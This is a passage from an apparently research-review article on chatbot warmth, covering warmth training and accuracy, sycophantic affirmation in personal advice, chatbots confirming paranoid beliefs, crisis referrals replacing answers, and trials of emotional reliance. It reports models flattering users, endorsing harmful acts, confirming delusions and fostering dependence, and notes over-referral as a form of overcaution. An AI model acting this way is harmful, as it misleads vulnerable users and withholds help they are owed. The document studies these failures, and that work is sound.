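Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples on subjects similar to those in the tests. In one version, GPT-4o answered everything warmly. In the other, it used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support.

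Uniform warmth now lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by about half a point on average, compared with nearly six points after training on ShareGPT. This is the best evidence that warmth training doesn't have to damage factual knowledge, particularly since none of the training examples came from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA.

Several things changed at once, though. The dataset was smaller, GPT-4o wrote its replies, and some examples came from the training portions of MedQA and GSM8K, so the models had trained on questions similar to those in the tests. The dataset also had no no-tone version. The training may also have added less warmth. On CounselBench, a test of replies to mental health questions, Llama-8B rose from 3.47 to 3.61 out of 5, compared with 4.28 after warm training on ShareGPT. Qwen3-8B fell from 3.95 to 3.56. CounselBench is a rough measure because it contains only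 100 distinct questions, but if a model became less warm, that might explain why it stayed accurate.

Matching the tone to the task helped most with honesty. The Disinfo questions come from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will say something that contradicts its own beliefs. In Shi and colleagues' version, uniform warmth lowered the honesty score by 9 to 23 points, depending on the model. Models with matched tone scored 7 to 29 points higher than the uniformly warm ones. Both groups answered the same questions, so the comparison suggests that warmth that doesn't suit the task can make a model less honest, which seems at odds with the paper's title.

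Llama-8B also sided with the user slightly less often after training with matched tone, in 90.4% of cases instead of 96.3%. But all three models scored two to four points lower on MedQA with matched tone than with uniform warmth, and Llama-8B's score on a coding test fell from 43% to 32%.

### Factual questions from upset users

Shi and colleagues created EMOFACT to test models on questions that mix facts and feelings. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and made eight versions of each by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after it. They tried these on Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1 and the versions of each trained on the smaller dataset.

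Adding an emotional sentence to the question lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by one to five points in all six models, and lowered medical reasoning scores in five of them. The largest drop was in Llama-8B without fine-tuning, which fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent users to crisis services instead of answering. Nearly all of that drop came from messages with the emotional sentence after the question, where accuracy was 17%, compared with 42% when it came first.

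Warm training did not make the models consistently more sensitive to emotion. On medical reasoning, the warm Llama-8B lost only four points. This conflicts with the earlier finding that users' sadness reduced a warm Llama-8B's accuracy far more than the original's. But the two warm versions were trained differently, and EMOFACT mostly uses the stricter answer formats. It also doesn't test sad users who hold a false belief about the answer, the combination that produced the largest losses in the earlier experiment.

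On some measures, the models did better with emotional users. All six scored 5 to 24 points higher for honesty on MASK when the request included emotion, and they agreed slightly less with the user's opinions. Shi and colleagues suggest that an emotional message makes a model more cautious. That would also fit the crisis referrals, since a more cautious model may both refuse to write disinformation and fail to answer a medical question.

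### Warm prompts and honesty

Shi and colleagues ran their own experiment with system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8B. They didn't train the models, so forgetting cannot explain the results. The table shows accuracy, or honesty for MASK, under three of their eight prompts. "Warm" is the prompt from the earlier paper, and "accuracy first" allows warmth but puts correctness ahead of it.

| Model and test | Minimal | Warm | Accuracy first |
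|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MASK | 12% | 44% | 66% |
| Llama-8B, TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| Llama-8B, MedQA | 55% | 43% | 59% |
| Llama-8B, MASK | 50% | 38% | 85% |

A warm prompt made GPT-4o-mini considerably more honest on MASK, and an even more emotional prompt, which put emotional connection above everything else, raised its score to 51%. This result counts against the view that warmth always makes a model less truthful. Shi and colleagues suggest that a prompt about caring for the user makes the model less willing to endorse harmful or false claims. But the same warm prompt made Llama-8B less honest and reduced its accuracy by 12 points on MedQA and 16 on TruthfulQA. These large losses followed from a prompt alone, so a change in training data can't explain them.

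The accuracy-first prompt did better than the warm one in every comparison, but it did not make the models much less agreeable. Even under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user's opinion 89% of the time and Llama-8B did so 77% of the time.

### Training on an empathy reward

The experiments so far changed the examples a model imitated or the instructions it received. Shi and colleagues also report one reinforcement learning run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on PERM's reward. This reward combined empathy scores from an open model, GLM-4-9B, with a smaller penalty for poor general quality. The table shows some of the results after 500 training steps.

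| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling quality (CounselBench, 1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Empathy improved while factual recall and honesty fell, as one would fear from a reward that gives accuracy so little weight. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one run of one model, and Shi and colleagues call it preliminary. MASK has only 125 questions, so the fall in honesty is seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. The fall in recall is about 30 answers out of 500 and is harder to dismiss, although some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently from the exact match required.

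The run also lacks a control model trained on the same prompts with a reward that ignored empathy, although Shi and colleagues objected that the earlier experiment had no version trained without the warm tone. The control matters because reinforcement learning on thousands of short emotional messages might weaken trivia recall whatever the reward was.

### An experiment that would decide it

A better test would start from one set of conversations and have the same model rewrite every reply in a warm, a neutral and a cold style, with a check that the facts stayed the same. The neutral version, which has been missing, would go through the same rewriter without pushing the tone in either direction. Researchers would also keep the original replies to see what effect rewriting itself has.

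They would then train small and large models on each version, using both papers' settings and several random seeds. The questions would be the same for every model, in free text and as multiple choice, with and without sadness and false beliefs. Two quantities would answer most of the dispute:

cost of warmth = errors after warm training − errors after neutral training

extra agreement = cost of warmth with a false belief − cost of warmth without one

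If forgetting explains the losses, the warm version of a model should make about as many errors as the comparison version given the same amount of training, even if both make many. If warmth itself is responsible, the warm version should make more errors even in large models and after light training, and the gap should grow when the user is sad or mistaken. Existing results suggest that warmth raises the error rate by less than 7.43 points on plain questions and has a clearer effect with sad or mistaken users, but this is a prediction from experiments that were not designed to be combined.

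A much cheaper version would still help. Researchers could train Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B on the 1,617 original replies, with the original settings, and repeat the free-text tests. They should also add a current model, since the newest in either paper dates from 2025. The equivalent test for an empathy reward is to repeat PERM's training with only the general quality score, using the same prompts and number of steps. If factual recall fell just as far, the empathy scores would not be the cause of the drop.

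## Validation in personal advice and in distress

A warm model's errors are harder to check in personal advice than in trivia, because nobody can look up whether a man was right to walk out of his cousin's wedding after a quarrel. If he describes the quarrel to a chatbot and it takes his side, he may well like the reply, and his rating is often the developer's only evidence of its quality.

### How often models take the user's side

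In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models affirmed what people had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several open models, all now superseded. For open-ended questions, the researchers counted only replies that took a clear stance for or against the user's action.

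The first set of texts contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. Reddit users and professional columnists affirmed the person's actions in 39% of cases, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. Its charts show differences from the human rate, which suggests that 48% means percentage points (87% against 39%) rather than a relative increase (58% against 39%). The headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is ambiguous in the same way, but the gap is large on either reading.

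The second set came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster, and the models cleared the poster of blame in 51% of them.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear stance. But the typical model took a clear stance on only about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed the act in roughly a tenth of its replies. The other replies were neutral or irrelevant, or they helped without comment, which a user could also take as approval.

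### Reddit's verdict as a standard

Reddit votes are an unreliable guide to who was wrong in any one dispute, because voters read only one side and judge it by their own, largely American, norms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they used the top comment as the verdict, so a single popular reply represents all the voters. The human rate of affirmation on these posts is 0% only because the researchers excluded every post whose author was judged not to be in the wrong.

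The models also had to answer with only a verdict. Flipping a coin would clear half of these authors, so the 51% shows that the models often disagreed with the crowd, but does not by itself show that they favoured the user. The advice requests are better evidence of that, because the people who answered them could side with the asker or not.

Even there, the right answer can depend on missing facts. In one statement from the third set, someone planned to make a man wait for a video call without explaining why. Gemini called this passive-aggressive, while GPT-5 replied that it was fine to set that boundary. Gemini's reply is better if the man was a patient boyfriend, but GPT-5's is better if he was an ex-partner who wouldn't stop calling.

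The verdicts are more useful in bulk, where individual mistakes matter less, and Cheng and colleagues got similar results using judgements from paid online workers instead. But people's replies are not always a good model for a chatbot. One person who asked for advice about feelings for a younger colleague was told, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." A chatbot trained to be as blunt as the crowd might give sounder verdicts that few users would listen to.

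### What affirmation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes where other users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the other users. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

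The table shows the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on scales that run to seven.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
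| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the affirming model were about 25% more convinced they were right, 10% less willing to make amends and 13% more inclined to use the model again. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who received disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received affirmation.

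These differences combine the effect of affirmation with the effect of disapproval. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Someone who had talked to no chatbot might fall anywhere between the two groups.

No one had established who was at fault in the live conflicts, and the disapproving model condemned users even when they were blameless. If a friend had treated a participant badly, a weaker urge to apologize would do no harm. The imagined disputes are stronger evidence on this point because the crowd had at least found the author at fault. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, and none checked later whether anyone had reconciled.

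One likely reason for the effect is that the affirming model brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving model did.

In the first experiment, half the replies used the casual, intimate voice of a close friend, but readers' conviction and willingness to make amends did not differ significantly from those of readers who saw a plainer style. The verdict caused the damage, and a warm reply could disagree without losing its effect. Participants in the second experiment trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but its verdict influenced them just as much.

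Participants also showed little sign of noticing that the adviser was taking sides. Cheng and colleagues found that, in the earlier version, 7% of people given affirming replies and 8% of those given disapproving ones described the AI in their own words as objective or unbiased, which was not a significant difference. This is a rough measure, since most people didn't mention objectivity. In the live chat, neither model was objective, because each had instructions to reach a fixed verdict whatever the user said. Users who mistake partiality for fairness cannot correct it through their ratings, and in these experiments the ratings favoured the affirming replies.

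### How users rated real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for the same behaviour in ordinary use. It used Claude models to check 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs or leave moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind.

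The chatbot rarely invented things outright. False beliefs were most likely to arise when it sycophantically confirmed what the user already thought, most commonly about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. In conversations about romantic relationships, for instance, users asked whether a partner loved them or was manipulating them, and the chatbot answered confidently based on one person's account.

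The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average in every subject area, so the choice of topic does not explain the difference.

The pattern changed when the transcript showed that the harm had actually happened. If users had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, their ratings fell well below average. Some of them said "it wasn't me" about the message. If users had adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average. Users can therefore give a thumbs-down for a harm they recognize, but someone who now believes that his neighbours are spying on him has no reason to give one.

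The categories are debatable, however, because a chatbot that regularly tells people who is right can count as a risk even when its judgement is sound. Some of the extra thumbs-up may come from people who wanted a direct answer and got a good one. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they can't show that a user would have liked a more careful reply less.

More recently, Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. Anthropic changed its training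 data in response and says that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that developers can reduce the problem when they target it.

### Comfort and welfare in distress

Therapists have long had to both comfort clients and disagree with them. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, reviewed ten guidelines and manuals for mental health professionals from the United States and Britain. Eight stress empathy or emotional intelligence, nine stress the bond between therapist and client, and seven call for redirecting the client, for example by challenging their thinking. A client can feel empathy immediately but may not benefit from being challenged until weeks later.

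Repeated reassurance can earn high ratings for empathy while strengthening the habit of seeking it. Suppose a woman with health anxiety asks a chatbot whether a mole that her doctor has already checked could be cancer. A calm answer brings relief, and the first time it may be what she needs. But no answer can remove the doubt for good, and when it returns she asks again because asking helped last time. According to the usual cognitive behavioural account, each round of relief strengthens the habit, and she never learns that the doubt would have faded by itself. If she rates every answer 9 out of 10, the average is 9 whether she asks once or twenty times in an evening, so it doesn't reflect how often she seeks reassurance.

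Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, quote a Reddit user with anxiety who described something similar. When the user asked for statistics on illnesses, ChatGPT supplied them without question and offered more, which worsened the anxiety. This is only one account, and the chatbot provided figures rather than soothing words, but it was just as compliant.

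When a user has a delusional belief, a chatbot's agreement relieves the fear of being alone with it. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations, typically 30 to 50 exchanges long, in which users suspected that people were following or plotting against them. They mentioned technical glitches or odd timing and asked, "am I crazy?" The chatbot replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and users took each confirmation as further proof. Some users who adopted false beliefs in this way ended relationships or sent accusing messages. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended, so the agreement still comforted them despite these losses.

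Hindustan Times reports a psychiatric explanation of such cases that involves more than sycophancy. Chatbots also copy a person's way of speaking and build on what the person has told them before. Marc Augustin, a psychiatrist who co-wrote a review of the subject, says this makes people feel they are talking to someone rather than a system. If he is right, a warm and attentive style could make false agreement more convincing, although a friendly tone had no such effect in Cheng and colleagues' short experiment on ordinary quarrels.

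A chatbot can keep someone in crisis company, but it cannot visit, prescribe medication or find a safe place to stay, any of which the person may need. Half of the guidelines that Moore and colleagues reviewed include an instruction for professionals to admit a client to hospital when necessary. About one in 300 of the December conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to safety.

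Yet a referral can feel like a rejection, as it did to the user whose message about suing a sister received sympathy and a refusal. A user in distress might rate an hour of gentle conversation more highly than a request to call somebody now. Adding a phone number to the reply to every sad message doesn't solve this, since most people who are upset are not in danger. When someone is in danger, the reply has to keep them talking and also get another person involved, but their rating that night will mostly reflect how kind the reply sounded.

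### Dated tests and newer claims

Moore and colleagues also tested models in use in early 2025, including GPT-4o, on messages from people with symptoms such as delusions and suicidal thoughts. The models sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, and larger and newer ones had the same failings. The researchers thought sycophancy was the likely cause, though a model could also fail to recognize a delusion. They were testing whether a model could replace a therapist, a stricter standard than most general chatbots claim to meet.

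Those results no longer describe the models people use. OpenAI says sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in GPT-5, and Google says it trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, according to Hindustan Times. Both companies are describing their own models. A lower overall rate is also weak evidence of how a model will answer the fortieth message from a man who is sure that his colleagues are following him, because such conversations are too rare to affect the average much.

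### Users who say that affirmation helped

Noshin and colleagues studied how users see sycophancy. They searched the r/ChatGPT forum for words related to flattery and agreement, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery merely irritating. Some detected it by proposing bad business ideas or by pretending to be somebody else. These users noticed the sycophancy, but people who post about it are not typical users.

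The researchers also conclude that affirming replies help some people who are dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and that developers should not try to remove sycophancy altogether. The first conclusion deserves to be taken seriously, because a woman whose family never believed her may have waited years to hear that her reaction made sense. But the evidence comes from users' own accounts, and nobody checked how they fared later. Users on the same forum also warned that isolated people were the most likely to become attached to constant approval, which could turn them against friends who were trying to help.

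Some of this disagreement is about what "sycophancy" means. Noshin and colleagues use the word for aligning replies with a user's preferences, beliefs or self-image, which can include validation. If the chatbot tells the woman that she didn't deserve how she was treated, and she didn't, its reply is both true and kind. Her benefit is a good argument for validation and warranted agreement, but it doesn't show that she would gain from a chatbot that agreed with everything.

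Psychologists report a similar mixture. In an April survey by the American Psychological Association, reported in Hindustan Times, 68% of more than 1,200 psychologists said their patients felt validated by chatbots, and many said patients used them to practise healthy ways of coping. But 36% said patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients. These are percentages of psychologists, each of whom may have had a single patient in mind, so they don't measure how common these outcomes are among patients.

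### Where validation becomes endorsement

Suppose a user writes, "My flatmates went quiet when I walked in again. They're planning to get rid of me. I'm not imagining it, am I?" The table shows how four sentences a chatbot might write in reply would hold up under two explanations of the silence.

| Sentence in the reply | The flatmates want her out | They had been arguing with each other |
|---|---|---|
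| "It's horrible to feel unwelcome in your own home." | True | True |
| "Anyone might wonder about a silence like that." | True | True |
| "You're not imagining it." | True | False |
| "Find somewhere else before they force you out." | Perhaps wise | Bad advice |

The first two sentences validate her feelings, and they are true whatever the flatmates were doing. "You're not imagining it" goes further and endorses her account of the flatmates, which is all the chatbot knows about them. It is also short, kind and probably what she most wants to hear. A better reply would keep the first two sentences and then say, "I can't tell from here what they were talking about. Has anyone said anything to you directly?"

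That reply allows that she may be right. If she pastes in a message from a flatmate asking her to move out by Friday, the chatbot should agree that they want her gone. Its answer should change with the evidence, but its tone can stay the same.

If she writes instead that the flatmates are sending her signals through the hall lights, the second sentence no longer applies, since most people would not wonder about that. Even careful sympathy can mislead someone in this state. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of relatives who read such conversations and found that the person had taken ordinary supportive language as evidence for the belief. The chatbot can still say that this sounds frightening, but it should add that it sees no reason to think the lights are signals, and encourage her to talk to someone who can see her in person.

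### From liking affirmation to training on it

Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that an adviser who takes people's side changes what they intend to do, and that people prefer such an adviser. They do not show that training on empathy ratings makes a model take sides. In the live chat, GPT-4o affirmed users because it was instructed to. The 11 models were all trained differently, and we can't tell from a survey of their replies which part of the training made them agreeable. The researchers asked participants to rate quality and trust, but not empathy.

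*Who's in Charge?* tests a preference model, another name for a reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 artificial conversations, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each, and the preference model picked the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little when there were more replies to choose from. Users had tended to rate such conversations favourably, but this broader reward neither amplified nor removed them, although other replies were available. The result is rough because the model that graded the replies sometimes scored apparently equivalent replies differently.

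Perceived empathy may behave differently from both. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on preference labels leads models to confuse support with endorsement, but they report no experiment of their own. Chi and colleagues found that soothing and endorsing are only weakly related, which suggests that a model could learn either without the other.

A developer could check this easily with replies like those about the flatmates. Raters would score two versions of a reply for empathy alone. One would stop after "Anyone might wonder about a silence like that", and the other would add "You're not imagining it". If, across many pairs, that addition raised the score more than a harmless sentence of the same length did, a reward for empathy would push a model towards endorsement.

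## Emotional reliance on the chatbot

Someone who feels understood by a chatbot has a reason to go back to it, which is not a problem in itself. Going back becomes emotional reliance when the person depends on the chatbot for comfort or reassurance and this displaces other support or is hard to give up. Researchers and journalists often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" loosely for any of the following, which need different measures.

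| What happens | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Frequent use | Minutes or sessions per day, from the company's logs |
| Preference | Which of two chatbots people choose, or how they rate each |
| Attachment | Distress when access ends, and turning to the chatbot when upset |
| Displacement of human contact | Time spent with other people, compared with a similar group who don't use the chatbot |
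| Loss of control | Failed attempts to cut down, or continued use despite harm to work, sleep or relationships |

Company logs record chatbot use in great detail but contain little information about attachment, lost human contact or loss of control. For example, a translator may keep a chatbot open all day and feel nothing when the contract ends, while a widower who talks to one for ten minutes each night may dread losing it, yet still see his friends as often as before.

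### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

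None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. The engaging voice was the trial's closest equivalent to a warmer chatbot, so this is evidence against the idea that a warmer manner quickly makes people dependent, but only mild evidence, because the trial never varied how empathetic the words were. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the research that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use, but the paper's abstract now reports no significant effect of conversation type.

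The researchers found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. They did not randomly assign participants to heavy use, so this result does not show that heavy use causes loneliness, though it is often quoted as if it did. For example, a man whose marriage ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer because he was lonely. OpenAI says the trial's design cannot establish causes for such links, including the worse outcomes among people who saw the chatbot as a friend.

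The trial also had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier version of the results, in which participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Either change could have happened without the chatbot.

### Making a chatbot seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's manner directly. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that represents a trait inside a model. Adding it to the model's internal activity while it writes makes the trait stronger:

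steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

Here the trait was relationship-seeking, and the model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. At λ = +1 the chatbot was warm and encouraged users to bond with it, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five λ settings, and to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or British politics. Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

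The table gives average differences in points on scales that run to 100. The first column compares all relationship-seeking versions with all relationship-avoiding ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking chatbot | Emotional topics |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
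| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Participants with a relationship-seeking chatbot also reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended. These results are all randomized, so the chatbot's manner does increase self-reported attachment. But the topic raised reliance about three times as much as the manner did. Part of that may come from the questionnaire, which counted acting on the chatbot's advice as reliance, even if the advice was to phone a sister.

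Relationship-seeking is also broader than perceived empathy. It included humour, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure, as well as signs of concern for the user. The trial did not test a chatbot that acknowledged feelings well but claimed none of its own, which might not have the same effect. The main comparison is between warm and cold versions, so it doesn't show how much making an ordinary chatbot a little warmer would increase attachment.

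### Wanting it more and liking it less

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because participants grew used to the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more. Over the same month, participants felt less understood but sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between wanting and liking, which psychologists associate with dependence.

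They then looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This was more common with relationship-seeking versions. The researchers express the difference as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one additional person to have the bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with treatment − risk without it)

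The number was 23, or a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, it was 11, or about 9 points.

"Wanting" here means sadness when conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can be sad about losing access without having lost control of their use, so the result does not mean one new addict for every 23 users. The test for the figure of 23 was one-sided (p = 0.025), so it could detect only an increase in risk.

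The researchers also tried to check attachment through behaviour. At the end of the month, they let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and about 44% did. The relationship-seeking versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 15.8% felt worse afterwards. Participants in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once were about half as likely to say goodbye, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

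Moderate relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) had the strongest effects on both appeal and attachment, while the most intense version put people off. A developer who tuned a chatbot on early ratings would therefore tend to settle near the point of highest attachment without aiming for it. Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on the same scale. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed, so a developer could choose a more reserved chatbot without expecting users to find it less useful.

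A month of relationship-seeking by the chatbot had no discernible effect on participants' emotional health or on their social health, a combined measure of loneliness and connectedness. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This rules out a large average harm or benefit over four weeks. Participants felt somewhat better right after talking to a warm chatbot, but this effect faded over the month.

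### Relief from loneliness

Other researchers have found that chatbots do relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after spending 15 minutes on one activity. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to an AI companion and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another person. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose among those who sat alone without a device or pet.

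The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to another person. That other person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result does not show that a chatbot comforts people as well as a friend does. In a further experiment, the researchers compared a companion chatbot with an assistant that did not express empathy and with a much simpler chatbot, and found that feeling heard was especially important in explaining the relief. Perceived empathy therefore benefits people here, even if it also makes them want to return.

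Their one-week study also found that the companion consistently reduced loneliness. About 23% of those assigned to chat every day dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group, though the researchers checked whether this difference could explain the result.

These findings need not conflict with the month-long trials. Suppose a woman's loneliness score is 40 each evening, drops to 33 after a chat and is back at 40 the next evening. A researcher who measures her loneliness before and after each chat will record a seven-point drop every day. One who compares the first evening with the thirtieth will record no change. The woman might reasonably value the relief even if it doesn't last.

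The comparison group matters as much as the duration.

| Trial | Comparison | Duration | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Before and after one chat | 15 minutes | Fell |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and type of conversation | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
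| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot | 4 weeks | No discernible effect on social health |

Guingrich and Graziano provide the cleanest comparison between using a chatbot and not using one. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Replika did not significantly change loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the game players, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

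In the four weeks after the study, 22% of people assigned to Replika continued using it at some point, while 62% of those assigned to word games continued playing them. Three weeks with a companion chatbot therefore did not create a lasting habit in most people who had not sought one out. People who download such an app because they are lonely may respond differently. The few who keep using it may also differ, since 6 of the 14 who continued with Replika were still using it at the follow-up.

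### Giving up AI for two weeks

Unlike these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* took chatbots away from people who already used them regularly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and participants in that group reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16, though only 442 people answered that survey. The effects are small. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

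This is the strongest randomized evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but it reveals very little about the role of warmth. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. In their comments, some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. A chatbot that only explained spreadsheets could have the same effect, and a trial comparing a warm chatbot with a cold one would not detect it because both groups use a chatbot.

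People who normally spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had had an account for longer did. If heavy daily use caused loneliness, as the correlations in the ChatGPT trial suggest, the heaviest users should have gained the most from a break. Since they didn't, it seems more likely that lonely people use chatbots more, though participants' estimates of their daily use may have been too rough to reveal a difference.

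### When the chatbot changes

A company can also take away a chatbot's personality. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and other researchers examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

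This is good evidence that some people become attached, since distress at separation is one of the usual signs. It doesn't show how many do, because the people who post on such forums are often the keenest users, who have the most reason to write when something goes wrong. It also doesn't show that empathy is the cause, since many Replika users were objecting to the loss of a sexual feature. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI system is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. He is more concerned that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's later decisions.

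Clinicians see a different group, people who are already in treatment. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 36% of psychologists reported patients dependent on a chatbot. Hindustan Times does not define dependency, so one psychologist may have been thinking of a patient who checks every text message with ChatGPT and another of a patient who stopped seeing friends.

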